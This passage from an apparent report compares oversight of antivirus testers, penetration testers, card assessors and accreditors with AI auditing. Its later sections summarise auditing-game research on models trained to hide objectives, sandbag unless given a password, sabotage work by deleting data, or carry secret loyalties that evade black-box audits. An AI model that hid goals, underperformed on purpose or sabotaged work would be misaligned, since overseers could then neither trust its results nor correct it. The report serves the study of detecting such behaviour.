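The tester's report must disclose who funded the test, any conflicts of interest and how the tester obtained the products. AMTSO then decides whether the test complied and publishes its finding along with the plan and the comments. AMTSO judges only the process and expressly does not vouch for the accuracy of the results.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) describes a recent test. The testing firm MRG Effitas gave notice of the test on 20 May and started it on 26 May. It published results for eight products on 24 August, and final comments closed on 1 September. AMTSO confirmed that the test complied.

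Only two of the eight vendors became participants. In AVLab's January 2026 test, the vendors of two of the 16 products did. The participants' products were all from Avast, Avira or Norton, which are owned by the same company, Gen. The rule against changing a product just to affect a test covers every vendor, but most vendors in these tests had not promised to disclose differences between the tested product and the one they sell.

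The standard also lets testers charge vendors to dispute results. A vendor that pays may get mistakes in its results corrected while mistakes in a rival's results remain. If a tester excludes some vendors from the dispute process, it must disclose this in its report, but readers still have to work out how much the exclusion affected the ranking.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to the standard is that the companies under test helped write it. Ten of the 15 members of the group behind the 2019 version worked for vendors and only two for testing labs. AMTSO's *Membership Agreement* (2025) states that standards come from a voluntary consensus with a balance of interests, and forbids members from combining their votes in ways that would undermine it. Testers also help run AMTSO. Two people from testing firms and two from vendors were elected to its board in 2025, and its current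 president comes from Artifact Security, a testing firm.

The 2019 text of the standard lets testers include a product against its maker's wishes, and commits AMTSO to defending compliant tests in public and supporting testers' access to products. Vendors may have more influence as customers, because a voluntary standard can become hard for a tester to refuse if its largest clients insist on it. NSS's complaint cited an email in which a Symantec employee, who also sat on the group that wrote the standard, said Symantec would not deal with testing companies that didn't follow it.

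### What AI testers can borrow

Antivirus labs publish their methods but keep upcoming samples secret, much as hybrid benchmarks would for AI. This works because criminals keep producing new malware, so the labs don't have to invent threats, and they know the threats are realistic because somebody has used them. Tests of whether a model would sabotage its overseers have no such supply of cases. Someone has to make up each scenario, and it may not resemble any real danger.

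Tests of safeguards and hacking ability are closer to antivirus testing. People keep finding new jailbreaks and disclosing new software flaws, so an evaluator could collect recent ones for each round of tests. Old ones would still be useful for checking whether a developer had fixed known problems, just as the WildList was useful for checking whether antivirus products detected known viruses.

Advance notice of a test is riskier for AI than for antivirus products. An antivirus vendor with a few days' notice can learn little about malware that doesn't exist yet, but an AI developer that learns what kind of scenario to expect could train its model on similar ones. The evaluator could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to commit to a model version before seeing the test plan.

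The Qihoo case suggests checking the version that customers use. After a model's release, an evaluator could buy an ordinary account, repeat part of the test and check whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Doing this without the developer's knowledge would make it harder for the developer to serve the evaluator a special version. Retesting with new questions would also help with developers that test many private variants and report the best result.

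AI evaluators can also do something similar to renaming the tools, as the testers did with Tencent. They can change the file names, wording and layout that mark a scenario as a test, then see whether the model's behaviour changes. The result is harder to interpret than Tencent's because a model may still recognise the test from cues that nobody has thought to remove, whereas a program that looks for particular names loses its advantage once they change.

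AI developers could create a counterpart to the EICAR file by agreeing on a harmless request that every safeguard should block. Evaluators could send it before a test to confirm that the safeguards were on. This check could catch a configuration error like the one NSS described in its apology, though it would not measure how good the safeguards were.

Competition between testers may be the hardest part of antivirus testing to copy for AI. Qihoo lost its awards from three leading labs at once, so it couldn't point to a better result from one of them. Antivirus labs can usually buy the products they test, even if a licence forbids comparisons. An AI evaluator can do the same only after a model goes on sale. Before then, the developer can choose a single tester and turn away the rest.

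## How penetration testers and their tools are controlled

Penetration testers are paid to try to break into a client's computer systems to find weaknesses. Unlike antivirus labs, they always need the target's permission, and without it the same work would usually be a crime. Testers and criminals use much of the same software, so the industry has argued for decades about who should have it.

### From SATAN to Cobalt Strike

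In April 1995, security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that searched networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared it would show unskilled intruders where to attack. Farmer and Venema replied that intruders already had similar tools and that network administrators needed to see the same weaknesses. The predicted wave of break-ins didn't happen, though nobody carefully measured the program's effect.

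Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN by supplying working attack code for weaknesses instead of only reporting them. The code later became open-source. Testers use Metasploit because a scanner can report a flaw that isn't there, and a controlled attack shows whether the flaw is real. Intruders can use it to find out the same thing.

Cobalt Strike, which went on sale in 2012, followed the opposite policy. It imitates an intruder already inside a network, to test whether a client's staff would notice. The maker vets customers before selling them a licence. Criminals obtained copies anyway, disabled the licence checks and shared the cracked copies. Microsoft reports that attackers used one in 2021 against Ireland's health service, an organisation of more than 100,000 people, and forced it offline. Over about two years, attackers used such copies to try to infect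 roughly 1.5 million devices.

### The crackdown on pirated copies

In 2023 Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, went to court in the US alongside Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, the resulting order let them notify internet providers and emergency response teams, which helped take the criminals' servers offline. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes this as a change from the company's earlier approach of going after the control servers of one malware family at a time.

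Police followed in June 2024 with a week-long operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency. Europol says police flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation had fallen by 80%. *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits automated detection and takedown notices for faster removals. The figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it measures copies rather than attacks. Criminals may have switched to other tools, including free ones, in which case the fall did little to protect victims.

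Vetting also kept the tool from some defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) reports a complaint that the maker's policy left security vendors unable to defend against misuse. Meanwhile, criminals had the pirated version. The licence was still useful after the leak because it gave Fortra a copyright claim to take to court, which the maker of a tool that anyone may copy would not have.

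Cobalt Strike therefore shows that a licence can fail to keep a tool from criminals, but not how much more misuse there would have been without one.

### Whether public exploit code increases attacks

Better data exist on exploit code, meaning programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. The main study is Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, from 2021, which used records from nearly 500 organisations. It covers flaws made public between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code was available for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. From these figures a reader can work out how often attackers exploited each kind of flaw:

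with public code: 1.3 / 6.5 = 20%

without public code: (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

Flaws with public code were thus about eight times as likely to be exploited. Among exploited flaws, those with public code also saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. But 80% of the flaws with public code showed no sign of exploitation, and about two-thirds of exploited flaws had no public code.

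These are correlations. Researchers and criminals both prefer serious flaws in popular software, so some of the flaws would have attracted attacks even if nobody had published code. Published code may also help antivirus companies write signatures (patterns that identify an attack) and so detect more attacks, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, which covers the previous volume of the study.

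When exploit code came out before the fix, attacks started 98 days earlier on average. Cyentia found that companies also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53 for the others, although some researchers defend early release on the grounds that it speeds up fixes. SC Magazine reports that detection signatures took a median of 27 days after the fix when the exploit came first, and four days when the fix came first.

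Early release may not have caused all of this, since researchers sometimes publish early because a vendor is slow or attacks have already begun. Cyentia's partner in the study, Kenna Security, also sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Still, the data give a fairly good reason not to publish attack code before a fix exists. They provide much less evidence about code for flaws that already have a fix, which is what ExploitGym contains. It is plausible, and widely accepted in the profession, that being able to confirm a flaw helps defenders, but the study didn't measure that benefit or how much a whole toolkit such as Metasploit helps attackers.

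### How Britain qualifies its testers

Because restricting the tools works poorly, much of the control falls on the people who use them. The UK has three connected schemes.

CREST, a nonprofit founded in 2006, accredits firms and examines individuals. A firm has to pass an audit of its quality processes, data handling and technical methods. It resubmits its policies every year, and CREST reserves the right to reassess it fully every three years, according to its *Company Complaints Handing Process*. The exams for individuals include practical tasks. In 2022 the exam assessors came from member companies, according to that year's *Certification Appeals Handling Process*. CREST's current definition of an assessor requires only suitable skills and experience.

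CHECK is the scheme for government systems that hold classified information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on the subject, runs it. Three kinds of organisation have a say in whether somebody may work as a CHECK tester:

- CREST or a second exam body, The Cyber Scheme (2025), tests technical skill.
- The UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's own regulator, awards a personal title. A team leader needs a higher title than a team member.
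- The NCSC approves the person, who must also have security clearance.

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) also sets rules for the work. The firm and the client must agree the scope in advance, including the threats to consider. If the client insists on a test that the firm thinks is unsuitable, the report must record the firm's advice and the client's decision. The report must also list anything the client put off limits. Testers must confirm each flaw with positive evidence where possible and recommend a solution. Running automated tools without interpreting the results doesn't meet the standard.

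Clients choose and pay CHECK firms, so the conflict of interest is the same as in AI auditing. However, firms must send the NCSC their reports on all systems classified below SECRET. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says the NCSC samples this work at random during the year. The NCSC may therefore catch a careless firm even if the client does not, but it shares the results of these reviews only with the firm.

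CBEST, which began in 2014, covers banks and other important financial institutions. A regulator usually tells an institution to have a test, and the institution hires two kinds of specialist. One works out who might attack the institution and how, and the other simulates an attack on its live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average project at 9 to 12 months. Only a small control group inside the institution may know about the test, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

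The Bank of England accredits the specialist firms, which must also belong to CREST and employ people who have passed its advanced exams. CREST wrote those exams, and the regulators reviewed them. The regulator chooses which of the institution's services the test must cover. It can also demand every draft of the report, so it could notice if a serious finding disappeared between versions.

The institution must tell CREST if a tester tries to manipulate the process or the results. The tester must also tell the regulator if the institution leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns its security staff about the test, alters the final report or presses for a good result. The public gets only combined findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes common weaknesses from 13 tests, such as poorly stored passwords and staff who fell for deceptive messages, without naming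 any institution.

### How a tester loses status

CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2026) forbids testers from going beyond the scope in their contract. For a breach, or for preparing with unauthorised exam material, CREST can revoke all of a person's qualifications, ban them from its exams and inform "appropriate third parties".

Firms can lose their CREST membership after a complaint from a client or from CREST itself. Under its *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), CREST first sends the firm its initial view and considers the reply. It may then ask outside experts to review its recommendations, but the firm and the complainant must both agree to the experts. A firm that faces suspension or removal can appeal to CREST's international council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal.

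The process protects the accused well but gives the public little information. CREST keeps what it learns confidential, and even third parties who hear about a revocation may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a future client may never learn why a firm left the scheme.

### The leaked CREST exams

In August 2020, someone posted files about two of CREST's advanced exams on GitHub and Dropbox. Many of the files carried the branding of NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". CREST suspended the two exams while it reviewed their contents.

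CREST hired an investigator who had no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. Muncaster (2021) reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of which raised concerns. The inquiry found that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's rules twice between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had written notes based on them.

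CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer. CREST found no evidence that the company knew of or approved the conduct, or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group kept its membership but had to accept new requirements for its security and processes. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* (2021).

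Outsiders have had trouble judging these findings because CREST published a final statement and a report in August 2021 but kept the investigator's full report confidential. Vumetric's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021) recounts that former NCC Group employees had described a culture in which candidates saw marked copies of exams. That sounds broader than two occasions, and without the full report readers can't tell how the investigator dealt with it. The finding on unfair advantage apparently rested on a lack of anomalies among NCC Group's candidates, which is weak evidence for the same reason that a normal-looking benchmark score can't rule out contamination.

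CREST was also judging one of its own members, NCC Group. The chair of CREST's British branch, a director at NCC Group, stepped aside from the case, but the panel that decided how to respond to the investigator's report came from other member companies. CREST's president replied that all members pay the same fee, so a large firm has no extra financial influence over it. The SANS Institute, a training company that issues its own certificates, concluded that certification bodies need to be audited too.

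### Assessors for payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow a security standard written for the major card networks. Small merchants can often certify themselves. Large ones, and those that have had a breach, typically have to hire a qualified security assessor to confirm that they comply. As with CHECK, the client chooses and pays the assessor, but a merchant needs a pass rather than the list of flaws a CHECK client wants.

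| Scheme | Who approves the testing firm | Who else sees the report | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK | NCSC | NCSC, for systems below SECRET | A list of flaws and solutions |
| CBEST | Bank of England | Financial regulators, including drafts | A list of flaws and a plan to fix them |
| Payment cards | The card industry's standards council | The merchant's bank or the card networks | Confirmation that it complies |

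In eWeek's *Security Experts*, a security executive named Grossman complained that approved scanning companies, which check merchants' websites under the same standard, faced no repercussions if a merchant they had passed was later breached.

The best-known case is Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that suffered an enormous breach in 2008. According to Digital Transactions, assessors had found it compliant six times before the breach. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, who had an obvious reason to blame the assessors, said their reports had not been worth much and warned other companies against just hiring the lowest bidder. Securosis' *An Open Letter to Robert Carr, CEO of Heartland Payment Systems* answered that the assessors' job was to confirm a minimum standard, and that this had never meant Heartland was safe from attack. But it agreed that the lack of strict conflict-of-interest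 rules was a major flaw.

Target, the American retailer, passed an assessment about two months before attackers stole its customers' card data in late 2013. Two banks then sued Target and its assessor, Trustwave, in what Comodo called "a very unusual move". The banks later dropped the case, as Ground Labs notes, so no court decided whether an assessor owes anything to the banks that bear the losses.

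These two famous breaches show that a pass was weak evidence of safety, and that an assessor could be wrong with few consequences. They don't prove that the assessments were useless. Testing that would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without assessments. A company can also pass honestly and then let its security slip.

The card industry has since tightened its rules. PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) records stronger requirements on independence and conflicts of interest from May 2015. The council also reviews assessors' work, and its *Find a Qualified Security Assessor Company* publicly marks firms that have broken the rules as "In Remediation". A buyer can learn more from that label than from CREST's confidential process. However, the first principle in the council's *QSA Remediation Statement*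 is to uphold the best interest of the assessor's client, which is the merchant rather than the cardholder whose data is at risk.

### What AI auditing can borrow

The need for authorisation applies to AI evaluation almost unchanged. CBEST testers must have permission for every system in scope, because otherwise they could break the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and a client can't give permission for systems that belong to others. Likewise, when models compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests of their hacking ability, the developer's consent did not cover those organisations' systems. A contract can also protect the tester if the developer states in it which attacks are allowed and promises not to sue or close accounts over them. Researchers who test a model uninvited have no such contract.

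CHECK's rules for reports would suit AI audits too. METR chose to list the limits on its investigation at OpenAI, but a standard could require every auditor to state what the developer put off limits, what changed during the work and what advice the developer rejected. CBEST's duty to report pressure would be harder to copy, because it needs a regulator who can read the drafts and act on them.

Individual exams would make named people answerable for an audit, as CHECK does by having a team leader sign off each report. The exams would have to cover the right skills, because someone who passes a hacking exam may be poor at judging whether a model is deceptive. The NCSC gives buyers a similar warning that it hasn't assessed CHECK firms' ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems. CREST launched an AI Charter in June 2026, but NCC Group (2026) describes its nine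 principles as concerning the responsible use of AI in security work, and signing the charter doesn't test anyone's skill at auditing models.

The greatest difference lies in the findings. A tester can usually confirm a network flaw, and can repeat the attack after the client installs a fix to see whether it still works. People may disagree about how serious the flaw is, but seldom about whether it exists. Many findings about a model's behaviour are rates. Suppose a model deceives its user in 6 of 200 test runs, the developer retrains it, and it then does so in 2 of 200. The rate has fallen from 3% to 1%, but the standard error of the difference is:

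√(0.03 × 0.97/200 + 0.01 × 0.99/200) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

The improvement of 2 points could be noise. Even if the retrained model had deceived nobody in 200 runs, its true rate of deception could be as high as about 1.5%. An auditor and a developer therefore need to agree before the test on how many runs to do and what rate is acceptable. Network testers rarely have to settle these questions. The second test also needs new scenarios, in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

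## Testing auditors on planted flaws

An exam like CREST's tests a person's skill, but clients rely on finished reports. Laboratories check the accuracy of their results with a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends out samples whose contents it already knows. Suppose it sends 40 laboratories a bottle of water containing 10 micrograms of lead per litre. Each laboratory measures the lead as it would for a customer, and the organiser scores the answer:

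z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the true amount and σ is the size of error the organiser treats as normal. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and a score above 3 or below −3 is a failure. If σ is 1 microgram, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and fails. The organiser can also send clean water to catch laboratories that report lead when there is none.

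The repeat measurements in Gujarat compared one reading with another, and either could have been wrong. In a proficiency test, the organiser knows the answer because it made the sample. The AI equivalent is a model that researchers have trained to have a flaw. In an auditing game, a red team plants the flaw and a blue team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

### What a clean report is worth

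A reader needs to know how often an auditor misses flaws. Let r be the chance that a model is flawed before the audit, d the share of flaws the auditor finds and f the share of sound models it wrongly flags. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is:

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose the chance of a flaw before the audit, r, is 30% and the false alarm rate, f, is 10%. If the auditor finds 80% of flaws, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%. If the auditor finds only 30%, a clean report lowers it to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.63), or 25%, which gives the reader very little information.

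False alarms matter more when an auditor reports a flaw. A warning from the better auditor raises the chance that a model is flawed from 30% to 77%. If that auditor flagged half of all sound models, its warning would raise the chance only to 41%.

Measuring d takes many planted cases. An auditor that finds 8 out of 10 flaws seems to have a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The auditor would find eight or more flaws only 2.5% of the time if its true rate were at the lower limit, and eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. In the example above, the chance of a flaw after a clean report from this auditor could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 71–87%.

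### The first games

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Three of the four auditing teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access seems to have mattered. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes. But one failure could also reflect a team's skill or luck, and the game tested only one flaw.

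People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one agent solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability because Anthropic also used this game while developing it. A second agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, a result compatible with a true rate of 35–93%. A person still had to read its many transcripts to pick out the real problems.

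### A game the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One of these, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. The remaining three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to provoke false alarms.

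The blue team had three or four members and 160 person-hours to test the five models without retraining them. It classified only one correctly, flagging Oak as flawed. It also flagged all three sound models and cleared Cedar, which was flawed.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct example restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed Cedar. But the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks and became less suspicious of Oak. It finished with two of five right. Retraining also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers retrain models this way before testing them, since it can remove sandbagging even if nobody has detected it.

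### An audit that caught open sabotage

Anthropic had more success with a test of its own auditing procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not the other two. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

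The automated part of the audit clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the overall summary and average scores for the other two did not reveal it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A developer that publishes only the averages from such an audit could therefore hide a serious problem unintentionally.

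The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which made the test easier in an important way. The researcher, Sam Bowman, does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result may not apply to a less practised auditor. The sample was also tiny. Three finds out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and no false alarms on two sound models are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

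### Larger tests of automated auditors

AI agents make larger samples practical. AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten guesses per investigation. The agent named the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time using the best tool, which has a second model write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

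The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it caught 51.3% of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It caught 22.2% of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor that gave a client ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would not have done its job well. And because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure false alarms.

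*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) did include clean cases. Liu and Yang trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and mixed in eight clean models. One flaw made the model underestimate the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on a model always agreed, so the effective sample was 24 cases, and the confidence interval for the detection rate is 80–99%.

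But the agent also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. If 30% of models had a planted-style flaw, a report listing any problem would raise the chance that a model had one only to about a third. Most of these reports described something real, though often a very small irregularity. About 15% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find in the model. The agent's ranking of problems was more useful than the list itself, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

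The instructions had also told the agent which three kinds of problem to look for, though a real auditor seldom knows what kind of flaw a model has. A simple program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

### How much access helps

Weights and training data helped in the Marks game, and permission to retrain the models helped in the sandbagging game. But deeper access doesn't always help. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. Liu and Yang's agent described two neural networks about equally well with and without their weights.

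Goyal and colleagues studied this systematically by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's interior each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor itself was. The value of each resource depended on the task:

| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measuring whether a model treats two groups differently | More queries and a larger auditor |
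| Catching a developer that reports the model's answer to a different question | Access to the model's interior |
| Detecting lies by large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger auditor |

If a developer refuses an auditor access to a model's internals, the auditor could therefore sometimes ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues built the small models used in the first two tasks, so the exact trade-offs probably don't carry over to a leading developer's model. An auditor's prior knowledge also matters. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a fixed set of black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured, and seldom detected it even when the auditor did.

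### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The main objection to these games is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add the flaw through brief extra training on a single subject, which can leave obvious traces inside the model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a flaw is planted affects how easily it is found. They used 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. When they mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is more realistic, it was often harder to find with tools that examine the model's internals. It was much harder still to find when the model had picked it up by training on another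 model's example answers.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviours that nobody had planted, such as unexpected coding mistakes. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers gave it one of three tools for reading the model's interior, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than it did by reading the transcript alone. The researchers caution that these behaviours were simpler than the ones auditors worry about, and that real audits often ask what a model knew rather than what caused its behaviour. Still, a tool's success in an auditing game evidently doesn't guarantee that it will help elsewhere.

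However, planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe models that had been trained to give one-word decisions, which damaged their ability to explain their answers. Asking such a model for its reasons did not help an auditor find the flaw, although an undamaged model with the same flaw might have revealed it. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the altered model's weights with the original's to repair some of the damage. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to detect, because the red team trained them to underperform without having to reason about it in writing.

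The bias can therefore go in either direction, and a score from one kind of planted flaw is a poor estimate of an auditor's success with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in many different ways. If an auditor does badly on all of them, clients have good reason to doubt its reports that a model has no flaws. Doing well on these tests is necessary, but the auditor may still miss natural flaws.

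### Several institutes running the same test

Auditors can also check one another without a planted flaw by running the same test and comparing results. The government network NAAIMES has organised such joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

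The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. They divided up the work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. South Korea and Singapore later worked together to test agents for data leaks in more realistic office tasks, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes.

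The network's aim was to improve testing methods, not to grade the institutes. If two institutes get different results, they can look for the setting or grader that caused the difference. They learn less when their results agree, because nobody knows the right answer and institutes that share software can share its errors. The network could turn a joint exercise into a proficiency test by including some models with planted flaws and some without, with only the organiser knowing which are which.

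### Rechecks by uninvited researchers

Researchers outside any official arrangement can recheck an auditor's conclusions once a model is on sale, but they risk being sued or losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop developers from closing researchers' accounts for such research.

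Adoption was partial when the proposal appeared. Meta and Anthropic had terms covering good-faith research but kept "sole discretion" over what counted as good faith, so a company could decide whether the protection applied to a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Petri's users still risk having their accounts blocked.

Legal protections for testers also have gaps. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover security testing. He wanted lawmakers to extend them explicitly to tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

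Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that penetration testers have rules for this, but that when he found an AI flaw he wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in one company's model may also affect every product built on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a shared system for reporting AI flaws, based on the one for software, with automated checks of each report and a process for settling disputes.

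Shared reports could also help measure what share of natural flaws paid auditors find. Suppose outside researchers report 15 flaws in a model, and the auditor had already found 9 of them. If the two groups worked independently, the auditor's detection rate is roughly 9/15, or 60%. The true rate is probably lower, because both groups are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. The calculation also works only if the auditor recorded its findings before the outsiders published theirs.

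## Accreditation and proposals for an overseer of AI auditors

Testing auditors with planted flaws could show which ones are good at finding problems, but someone has to run the tests and decide what happens to the auditors who fail. In many industries an accreditation body does this. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet.

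### The accreditation chain

To accredit a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, an accreditation body sends assessors to check it against a published standard for how a competent laboratory operates. The assessors watch the staff at work and check the equipment, the records and the results of proficiency tests. The accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so the laboratory may be accredited to test for lead but not for bacteria.

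The accreditation body has to meet a standard too, and teams from accreditation bodies in other countries visit to check that it does. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which the government appoints and monitors. The US has several private ones that compete.

| Link | Who checks it | What they inspect | How it loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee of the standards organisation | Whether the text still suits current practice | The organisation revises or withdraws it |
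| Laboratory, certifier or auditor | Accreditation body | Staff at work, methods, records, proficiency tests | The body suspends it, narrows its scope or withdraws accreditation |
| Accreditation body | Foreign accreditation bodies, and in Europe the government | Its assessors at work, its files, its impartiality | Other countries stop recognising its decisions, or the government ends its appointment |

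Three international standards matter most for AI. Accreditation bodies use all of them to judge the second link, the organisation that does the checking.

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories that test or calibrate, and would suit a firm that runs capture-the-flag tests.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes or services, and would suit a firm that certifies AI agents.
- ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify how a company manages its AI, such as those that issue ISO 42001 certificates.

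None of them specifies how to measure whether a model is dangerous. A firm could follow its own procedures and still use a test that doesn't measure deception. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of whether each method supports the conclusions evaluators draw from it. Forensic science has such reviews for its examination methods.

### Enron's auditor and the regulator that followed

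Before 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls every three years. A board funded by the profession oversaw these reviews, and no major firm had ever failed one.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in outside partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000, so an honest report would have put both fees at risk. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte.

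Andersen's punishment came from the criminal courts rather than the accreditation chain. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then hardly any of the firm remained. Thousands of people lost their jobs in the collapse, most of whom had never worked on Enron, and the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Closing another would leave some large companies with very little choice of auditor, which makes the threat of closure less credible.

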